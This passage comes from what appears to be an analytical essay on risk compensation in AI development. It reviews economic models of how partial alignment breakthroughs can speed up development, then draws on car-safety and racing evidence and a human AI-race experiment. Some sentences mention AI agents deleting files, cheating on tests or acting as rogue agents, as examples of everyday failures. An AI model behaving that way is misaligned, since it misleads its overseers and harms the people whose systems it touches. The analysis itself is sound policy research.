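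In September 2026, some laboratory leaders endorsed a slower pace, which is the restraint that the model requires. If they act on this, the objection weakens. A successful campaign to slow AI would therefore make risk compensation a more serious worry than it was when Trammell wrote.

The reader also argued that much technical safety work helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, which makes it less likely that the one developer who underestimates the danger will press ahead. This point holds even if restraint becomes common. Trammell accepted that such work may avoid the problem. In his terms, it corrects the developer's estimate of *S* without necessarily raising *S*.

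### When to launch

In Trammell's model, the developer chooses how much capability to deploy. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, considers when to deploy superintelligence. He compares it to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first.

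He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, they have on average 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, so *x* would have to be below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, it would be 33%.

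When people can also choose to wait, safety work lowers the risk each year by some fraction of what is left. The best delay depends on both the initial risk and this rate of progress, as these results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
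| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher initial risk always justifies waiting at least as long as a lower one. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest delays occur when progress is moderately fast, or when it is slow and the initial risk is very high.

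Each entry comes from comparing one more year of safety work with one more year of ordinary deaths. Suppose that the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes 5 percentage points of risk. About one person in 40, or 2.5%, dies that year, and launching now would have had a 50% chance of saving them, so waiting loses about 1.25% in expectation. Waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 20%, waiting a year removes only 2 points of risk and loses about 2%, so it is nearly time to launch. The exact balance is at a risk of about 19%.

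If an alignment breakthrough cuts the initial risk from 80% to 50%, and later progress still reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best delay falls from 13.8 years to 9.4. In both cases people launch when the risk reaches 19%, so the breakthrough makes the launch earlier but no safer. If the breakthrough instead cuts the risk to 5%, people should launch at once, and they take a 5% risk rather than a 19% one. As in Trammell's model, a solution must pass a certain threshold before it reduces the danger that a rational decision-maker accepts. The people in Bostrom's model still benefit from the smaller breakthrough, because fewer of them die while waiting.

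A method that speeds up later progress has a more reassuring effect. If risk falls by half each year instead of a tenth, people who start at 50% risk should wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3%. Each year of waiting removes a larger share of the risk, so it is worth waiting until much less remains.

This pattern also holds in a more complicated version of the model, in which people care less about the distant future, gain less from each extra year of a very long life and enjoy a better life after success. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they launch when it reaches about 21%, whether it started at 50% or at 99%. The length of the delay depends more on these assumptions. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, discounting future years by 3% is enough to change the best plan from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

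Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. In one scenario, AGI is five years away. Once it arrives, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

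Safety tests can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. Bostrom adds tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk, and lets the launch date depend on the results. In one of his eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises in all eight because the decision-maker launches sooner after good results and later after bad ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that better evidence of alignment will lower the accepted risk, even if everyone uses the evidence properly.

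Critics mostly object to what the model leaves out. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats it as an argument for speeding up AI development, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. The model gives no weight to people who would never be born after a catastrophe, or to many living people's wish for their children to be happy or for the world to continue. Someone who would not trade humanity's future for a small chance at 1,400 years of life has no reason to accept the 97% figure. Bostrom replied to readers that he doesn't consider the model's perspective the correct moral view, only one part of a more plausible one. He had shown in 2003 that, if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile when they lower existential risk.

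The criticism is a convincing objection to using Bostrom's dates for policy, but it weakens his conclusions about a breakthrough less. Someone who counts future generations would insist on a much lower risk before launching, perhaps a fraction of 1%, but would still reach a point where further waiting was no longer worthwhile. A partial solution would bring that point closer without changing the risk they would accept.

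### A regulator that learns by waiting

Bostrom's decision-maker launches everywhere at once, but a regulator can also let a technology spread gradually. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast it should spread. The model economy has many sectors, such as schools, hospitals and factories, and each uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and they keep suffering damage that grows with the technology's power.

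The regulator doesn't know whether a disaster is coming. Let *μ* be its estimate of the chance that one is, and *λ* the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it were coming. Every year without one is mildly good news, and the estimate falls according to Bayes' rule:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

With a 20% starting estimate and a rate of 5% a year, *μ* falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year and reaches about 8% after 20 quiet years. The regulator should let a sector adopt the technology once the extra output this year is greater than the expected loss, which is

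μ × λ × η × (the loss if the sector cannot switch back)

where *η* is the chance that it can't. Sectors with small potential damage adopt first and dangerous ones wait.

In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. They also assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. By their formula, the first sector should adopt after about 18 years and the last after about 43.

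Suppose an alignment method halves the initial chance of disaster, from 20% to 10%. Under the same formula, the first adoption moves forward to year 12 and the last to year 32. In year 30, the regulator allows the technology in 81% of sectors instead of 29%, and the additional sectors are the more dangerous ones. The expected damage from a disaster in that year therefore more than doubles, even though a disaster is half as likely. Once the technology is fully adopted both with and without the method, expected damage is half as large with it. Over the whole future, with later damage discounted at 4% a year, the method reduces expected damage by only about 8%. Most of its benefit comes from earlier output. These results assume a regulator that makes no mistakes and counts all the harm.

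Halving the chance of disaster may be too generous an assumption. The harms Acemoglu and Lensman consider include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks, and much of this harm could come from systems that do exactly what their users ask. Alignment could also make a bad deployment easier to reverse, for example if systems reliably accepted shutdown. Cutting the share of sectors that can't switch back from a half to a quarter has nearly the same effect as halving the chance of disaster, with adoption running from about year 12 to year 34.

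Doubling *λ* lets the regulator learn sooner, because quiet years are more reassuring, but it also makes a disaster that is coming more likely to strike in any given year. At first these effects almost cancel, so the first sector adopts in year 17 instead of 18. Later the reassurance outweighs the added risk, and full adoption comes in year 32. A safety test is a better way to learn than waiting, because it can reveal a danger without anyone being harmed. With a test as reliable as the one in the earlier Bayes example, passing once at the start would lower the estimate from 20% to about 7%, and adoption would run from about year 9 to year 28.

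Faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption. When the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology does more irreversible damage. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner, and it is always best to adopt the technology eventually. An alignment solution that removed the worst outcomes could therefore make rapid progress a reason to adopt sooner. It would have to remove them quite reliably, since Acemoglu and Lensman find that any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

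Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the regulator learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If the regulator could learn more from using aligned systems in a few low-risk sectors than from waiting, some early adoption would be worth the risk as an experiment. They leave this possibility for later work, and warn that the values that determine the dates in their model are hugely uncertain.

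Companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. The regulator could correct this with a tax on its use, equal to the expected harm that falls on others. The right tax shrinks as the regulator becomes more confident and grows as the technology becomes more powerful. It disappears in the long run only if *λ* is greater than the technology's growth rate. A simpler policy is to allow the technology in low-damage sectors and ban it in the others until a set date. Under either policy, good news about alignment would lead a rational regulator to relax its rules in stages, with the most dangerous uses last.

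## Models of rival developers

A developer that delays a model for six months of safety work may lose customers to a rival. If the rival's model then causes a catastrophe, the careful developer suffers too. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to hurry that Trammell's lone developer lacks, but it can also give them a reason to hold back together. The effect of an alignment breakthrough depends on whether developers are hurrying or holding back when it arrives, and on what the breakthrough improves.

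### When racing pays more than pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow AI to a safe pace without a government making them. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and a year of racing adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold, much like the limit of Carlsmith's safety range, rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster strikes at a hazard of *λ*, the rate per year given that none has happened yet, and permanently ends both firms' profits. A system above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until the threshold catches up.

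Each extra unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at a rate of *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate of *β*. When both firms race, their profits therefore grow by α − β a year. When both pace, meaning that they advance along the threshold at speed *g*, profits grow by only g(α − β) a year, but without danger. Let *r* be the rate at which the firms discount future profits. If they start level at the threshold and the hazard above it is constant, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

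pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) a year in growth and *λ* a year in risk. Pacing is better whenever *λ* is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose the discount rate is 0.10, racing makes joint profits grow by 0.06 a year, and safety advances at half racing speed. The cutoff is then 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. The table shows what happens when an alignment method lowers the hazard, and then when safety progress also speeds up.

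| Hazard (*λ*) | Safety speed (*g*) | Cutoff | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 14.3 | 16.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.012 | 19.2 | 16.7 |

At a hazard of 0.05, both firms do better by pacing. A method that cuts the hazard to 0.02 makes racing more profitable than pacing, because the danger no longer outweighs the extra growth. Raising *g* to 0.8 makes pacing the better choice again, because firms that pace can then advance almost as fast as firms that race.

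A method that makes each step beyond the threshold less dangerous can therefore start a race. Automated alignment research could instead prevent one if it remained effective on each new generation of models, because it would keep extending the range of safe systems.

The lower hazard makes the world safer if the firms were already racing, but more dangerous if it leads them to switch from pacing to racing. Over 20 years of racing, the chance of disaster is about 63% at a hazard of 0.05 and 33% at 0.02, while pacing carries no risk. If pacing firms start racing because they wrongly believe the hazard has fallen from 0.05 to 0.02, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 63%.

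### Which outcome the firms reach

The table compares payoffs when both firms do the same thing, which does not by itself settle which equilibrium occurs. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its own. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the threshold. With a constant hazard they find three regions:

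- **Racing.** If *λ* is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has them pace forever from a level start at the threshold.
- **Mixed.** If *λ* is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Pacing.** If *λ* is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader paces at the threshold until the rival catches up, it gives up 1 − g units of capability a year, each worth *α* to it, and does not save the *β* that it would if the rival also slowed down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the mixed region, this temporary slowdown is worth 1.5% less to the leader than racing straight away. Both firms in that region would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

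In the worked example, joint growth of 0.06 could mean that *α* is 0.12 and *β* is 0.06, or that *α* is 0.08 and *β* is 0.02. With *g* at 0.5, the upper cutoff is 0.06 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so a hazard of 0.05 falls between them. The payoffs in the table are the same in both cases, but in the first the firms may still end up racing. The more a firm's profit depends on taking business from its rival, the harder it is to escape a race that both would like to stop.

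Faster safety progress shrinks the region where racing is an equilibrium, but may not eliminate it. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm can race. This can happen if the hazard begins at zero just above the threshold and rises steadily with distance, because the first steps past the threshold are then nearly harmless.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain. In the mixed region, pacing can rest on each firm's threat to race from then on if the other speeds up. The threat is weaker if a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. With *α* at 0.12, *β* at 0.06, *g* at 0.5 and a hazard of 0.05, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing if they can hide their progress for no more than about 14 years. If an alignment method cuts the hazard to 0.032, pacing still leaves firms slightly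 better off than racing, but that limit falls to about one year. Even a method that does not start a race can therefore make restraint more dependent on outside monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, the first of Amodei's three steps, could shorten the time a firm can hide its progress.

### Raising the threshold itself

A full solution raises the threshold above current capability rather than lowering *λ*. Suppose it raises the threshold to three units above the leading system. Both firms can then race safely until they reach it, which takes six years if *g* is 0.5 and 15 years if *g* is 0.8. After that, the firms must again weigh racing against pacing, unless the solution covers every system they will ever build.

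The threshold also matters if capability is already beyond it, as Amodei and others believe. With a hazard of 0.05 and *g* at 0.5, two evenly matched firms would rather pause than race only if they are less than about 1.8 units above the threshold, a wait of up to 3.6 years. If they are further above it, they would lose too much growth and be exposed for too long while they waited, so they keep racing. For firms three units above, a breakthrough that raises the threshold by 1.5 units would make a pause worthwhile. A partial solution can therefore lead firms to slow down as well as speed up.

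Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, that both firms know the hazard, and that a disaster costs them only their profits. If the firms also cared about harm to other people, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### A prize for arriving first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development. In the model, three laboratories go through a takeoff period that begins with a system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a share of its computing power to spend on capability research for the whole period, spends 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous, so a slower laboratory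 reaches each level of capability better prepared but also spends longer at that level.

The first pressure to hurry is competition for commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning, relative to a given rival, by about 2.5. If all three laboratories arrived a year sooner, their odds would not change, so each has an incentive to speed up even though the group gains nothing from it.

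The second is that a catastrophe at any one of the three laboratories destroys the business of all of them. A laboratory that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner, but two thirds of the expected loss falls on its rivals.

Gan combines these pressures by asking how much hazard one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. Let *N* be the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, *π* the prize's share of the industry's total value, and *κ* the strength of the contest (each month of head start multiplies the odds by e^κ). The hurdles are

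common rule: r

racing laboratory: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The common rule sets one research share for all laboratories, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the hurdle under this rule is 0.25% a month. A racing laboratory's hurdle is about 8.3% a month, or about 33 times as high, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest.

In the main case, racing laboratories finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 6%. Gan also works through a case in which racing has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe.

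| | Main case | Lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Takeoff when racing | 18 months | 18 months |
| Takeoff under a common rule | 69 months | about 48 months |
| Share of the risk gap due to the contest | 65% | 44% |

The last row averages the results of removing the two pressures in either order, because the order affects the result. If Gan removes the contest first, the contest accounts for 91% of the gap in the main case and 69% in the lower-risk case. The two pressures reinforce each other, and neither alone would produce a race as fast as 18 months.

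Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and a 40% risk under a regime of safety cases from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, the 5% safety share, a doubling of computing power every six months, the size of the prize and the discount rate. Gan then fits two important numbers to these targets, the productivity of safety research and the strength of the contest. Because the strength of the contest is set to make laboratories choose the 50% share, the model does not predict the 18-month race. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on all of these inputs.

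The fit also fails when the danger is small. If racing carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, laboratories would put more than half their computing power into research even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although they ask about AI in general, not a rapid takeoff.

### More safety research in a race

The small effect of extra safety spending is more relevant to an alignment solution. Gan finds that if every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would stop serving customers and raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement allows. A common limit on speed would reduce the risk to about 6% with the original 5% safety share, and to about 4% with a 25% share. In this model, extra safety spending therefore reduces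 risk much less than a limit on speed does.

An alignment breakthrough would probably make safety research more productive, which Gan models separately:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept a 50% research share | Share that racing labs choose | Resulting risk | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
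| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

Doubling the productivity of safety research would cut the risk to 32% if nobody changed speed. But racing laboratories speed up in response, which raises the risk to 44% and cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction. In the table, they race hardest where safety research is least productive and where it is most productive. In the first case they would learn too little by waiting to justify the delay, and in the second little danger remains for waiting to remove. Bostrom's calculations of the best delay have a similar pattern.

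The common rule also becomes less strict. By Gan's formula, doubling the productivity of safety research shortens the coordinated takeoff period from 69 months to about 40. This quantifies Aschenbrenner's prediction that a better alignment method permits much faster development even under a careful authority. At this faster pace, the risk under the common rule is still 3.5%, compared with 44% in the race.

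One careful laboratory cannot achieve much of this alone. If one of the three adopts the coordinated research share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is only about a quarter of the drop that a common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will slow the race.

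### When rivals cancel a safety improvement

Robert Trager, Eoghan Stafford, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues have built several models around a safety-performance tradeoff, in which a developer can get a more capable system at any given time only by accepting more risk. Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned one of these models into an interactive tool, illustrates the tradeoff with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a way to align many, though not all, AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company learns how to do it, but several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

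The explanation is risk compensation, which competition strengthens. One company uses the breakthrough to build a more capable system at the old level of risk and wins customers from its rivals, which then have to do the same. They may all end up with better products but be no safer than before, and in roughly the same competitive positions.

Rivals cannot cancel the improvement in this way if they are already at a performance boundary, where further capability is too expensive to pursue. This boundary works like the ceiling in Trammell's model, so small improvements may achieve nothing until alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary. Companies might also respond to a breakthrough by trying to push the boundary outward, which would bring back some of the risk.

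The kind of improvement also matters. Some cases in the same tool support Trammell's preference for safety work that does less for the most capable systems. Improving only the leader's safety can help too.

Modeling Cooperation says that a safety improvement could raise total risk, but considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, find that such increases arise more readily in their model of a race between two states. Each state gradually learns about a technology and decides whether to deploy the most capable version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The first to succeed wins. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by *e*, a measure of the enmity between them that lies between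 0 and 1. A state may benefit from waiting because it can deploy without risk once it reaches the highest level of knowledge.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most capable version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster per attempt, both states can settle on waiting, and will deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If that risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most capable version at once. Under the model's rules, if better alignment cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16%, the chance that the race ends in disaster would rise from about 4% to about 17%. Even cutting the risk per attempt to 5%, the lowest value in the example, would leave the chance of disaster at about 5%. These totals assume the states find the safest equilibrium available. States that were already deploying recklessly at 21% would gain from the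 improvement.

Bitter rivals are more likely to deploy recklessly, so a safety improvement is more likely to help when enmity is high, though enmity itself never makes the race safer. The most dangerous developer can be one that is behind, fears losing, and is close enough to win by taking a gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose the unsafe option.

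Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold a safety advance until it is good enough to make powerful systems much safer, or work on making less powerful versions attractive. The second suggestion seems safer because the first requires a researcher to judge correctly that rivals are holding back. If they are not, everyone goes without a protection that would have worked.

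### Compute prices and the alignment tax

An alignment tax can grow as systems become more capable, for instance if a stronger model needs proportionally more testing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what this means for a government that can influence the price of computing power. Each developer buys computing power and spends an amount *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety. These produce a level of performance *p*, which determines its chance of winning the race, and a level of safety *s*, which is its odds of not causing a disaster:

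p = B × Xₚᵇ

s = A × Xₛᵃ / p^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the spending is, and *a* and *b* measure how quickly safety and performance grow with it. When the tax, *θ*, is higher, each gain in performance subtracts more from safety.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(a − θb). With *a* and *b* both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if the tax *θ* is 0.5 and worsen by 16% if it is 1.5. Cheaper computing power leads developers to buy more of it, which makes a race between similar developers safer if *θ* is below *a*/*b* and more dangerous if *θ* is above it. The price affects whether developers can keep up with the safety work that a more capable system requires, but it does not change *θ*.

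A breakthrough that solved part of the technical problem and lowered *θ* from 1.5 to 0.5 would therefore reverse the effect of a tax on computing power. The tax would improve safety before the breakthrough, by making chips more expensive and slowing performance, but would reduce it afterwards. A government that wanted safer systems would then have reason to lift the tax.

Subsidies for one developer have less predictable effects. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the race as safe as one likes, because the favoured developer gets far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy may instead push its rivals to cut corners on safety. Even helping the more safety-conscious developer can make the race less safe, unless its rival is much less concerned about safety. The large-subsidy result assumes that a developer gains nothing from higher performance beyond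 its chance of winning. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they tested these claims by computer on many combinations of values instead of proving them.

In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is an especially promising policy. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work better. It would tie cheaper computing power directly to safety, but only if the audit could distinguish aligned systems from unaligned ones.

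### Why the models give different answers

In all of these models, a partial solution can lead rivals to develop faster, and the extra speed can offset some or all of the safety gain. A large enough improvement still lowers risk in all of them, either because nothing dangerous remains or because developers cannot go any faster. Risk rises only if developers were holding back and the improvement leads them to stop holding back, so none of the models implies that better alignment generally makes things worse.

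The two models differ on whether rivals can hold back without a law. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and can respond to a broken promise, so restraint can last if the hazard is high enough. In Gan's model, voluntary pledges fail because laboratories choose a fixed research share and cannot punish a rival that speeds up. Real companies can respond to each other, though not always quickly, so Gan's model may be too pessimistic about pledges. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only two firms, and a larger number might find it harder to watch one another and agree.

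The models also differ in where safety comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it arrives at a steady rate no matter who is racing, so developers can benefit from it just by waiting. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers have to use computing power for safety that they could have used to win, so a race can take resources away from safety work. A cheap alignment method that everyone could copy freely would fit the first model better. If each company instead had to apply the method to every new system at great expense, the second model would fit better, and competition would remain a reason for regulation even after researchers had discovered how to align AI.

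## Experiments and accident records

The models of lone and rival developers assume that people take more risk when they face less danger. Most of the evidence on whether they do, and how much more risk they take, comes from cars. Suppose a new kind of brake would prevent 100 deaths a year if everyone drove as before, but people drive faster because of it and cause 30 extra deaths. The offset is then 30%. An offset above 100% means the brake causes more deaths than it prevents, as a partial alignment solution can in some of the models.

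### Peltzman's study of car safety

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

The economist Sam Peltzman looked for this benefit in published accident figures. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he used the past relationship between the death rate and economic and other conditions to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, then compared that estimate with the actual figure. He found no overall benefit. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. He concluded that this harm offset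 virtually all of the benefit, because drivers who were less likely to die in a crash drove more aggressively. In a longer study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, he claimed only that the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Peltzman's result depends on his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, which nobody could observe. If the true figure was 60,000 but his equations gave 50,000, an actual toll of 50,000 would make the rules seem to have had no benefit when they had saved 10,000 lives. Joksch rebuilt the equations for his *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined different kinds of deaths. If more people take up motorcycling, more people outside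 cars will die even if car drivers don't change their behavior. Once Robertson accounted for cars and motorcycles properly, the results indicated that the rules had saved lives, and he saw no evidence of riskier driving.

Later estimates vary, but most are well short of a complete offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the direct effect of the devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found an important offset but couldn't measure it precisely. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests have found some offsetting but relied on aggregate data. A national death total can't show whether the drivers with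 the new devices were the ones who started taking more risks.

Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He said his critics accepted the basic theory but disagreed about the size of the response. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*, an article from his business school, says that seat belts did save lives, although more reckless driving cancelled part of the benefit. The fairest reading of the road data is probably that riskier driving offsets some of the safety gain, though how much is uncertain.

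### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing avoids many of the problems with road data. In NASCAR, the main American series, the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled and safety equipment is compulsory, as Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) explains. Researchers can therefore follow the same drivers on the same tracks as the cars become safer. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, did this for 1972 to 1993 and found strong evidence that safer cars led to more reckless driving. Accidents rose but injuries fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), so the reckless driving offset only part of the safety gain.

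Nesbit predicted in Jayski's *Study* (2007), an article on a racing news site, that NASCAR's forthcoming safer vehicle, the Car of Tomorrow, would bring more crashes even after drivers had got used to it. Andrew Maness later analysed 662 races from 1994 to 2013. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), he found that the new car, together with softer track barriers and a head-and-neck restraint, had increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%. More generally, a 10% improvement in driver safety raised recklessness by up to 3.8%. If that means each crash was 10% less likely to injure the driver but there were 3.8% more crashes, injuries fell by 6.6%, so the extra crashes offset about a third of the safety gain.

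Pope and Tollison (2010) found in *Rubbin' Is Racin'* that the head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. But accidents per race increased, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews, who had no new protection. An AI developer could shift risk onto others in a similar way. If it had a new method for keeping rogue agents out of its own network, it might feel safe enough to release more powerful agents into other people's networks.

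The offset seems to have been larger in Formula One. Safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, according to estimates in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*. The estimated driver response was stronger when the analysis considered only how survivable accidents were. AI developers might likewise take more risks after getting a better emergency shutdown than after getting a method that prevents misbehaviour, although one sport in one decade is weak evidence for that.

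Racing differs from ordinary driving mainly in how much drivers gain from speed. A racer who takes a corner slightly faster may win, while a commuter who speeds saves a few minutes and risks a fine. In the terms of Trammell's model, commuters are already near the ceiling, but racers would drive much faster if crashes did no harm. Like racers, AI developers are skilled and compete with each other, so one might expect a larger offset from them than from ordinary motorists. However, racers survive most of their crashes and can learn from them, whereas a developer that misjudges a catastrophic risk may not get another chance.

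### Hedlund's four conditions

James Hedlund, a road-safety researcher, proposed in *Risky business* (2000) that risk compensation is likely when people know a safety measure is there, feel its effect, have a motive to change their behaviour and are free to change it. This helps explain why the offset varies so much. Few drivers notice an energy-absorbing steering column, and it makes no difference to them until they crash. Drivers can feel antilock brakes working, and the Fraser Institute notes that those who have them tend to follow the car in front more closely.

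An AI developer with an alignment method would know about it, since its own staff would have built or adopted it. A method that someone quietly added to shared training software might go unnoticed, but a credible solution can't, because people must know about a solution to find it credible.

Developers would notice an alignment solution through a drop in everyday failures. If agents stopped deleting files or cheating on tests, engineers could spend less time supervising them. But developers could not perceive a fall in the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A method that removed common failures but left the rare, disastrous ones might therefore encourage bolder releases as much as a method that removed both.

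Revenue and competition would give most developers a strong motive to use the alignment method to move faster, as they do in models of competition between developers.

**Control.** Developers choose their own training runs and release dates, but a developer that already uses every chip it can buy has little room to speed up. A law requiring outside approval would also limit it, as a speed limit does a driver with new brakes. Governments can probably change this condition more easily than the others, since they can't make a developer forget its method and would struggle to make it stop wanting revenue.

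By these conditions, an unregulated developer with computing power to spare would probably compensate. Hedlund's list can't predict by how much.

### An experimental AI race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a study in which pairs of people acted as rival companies online. They recruited 471 participants and based their main analysis on 338, of whom 44% were South African. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

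Only the winner could then suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

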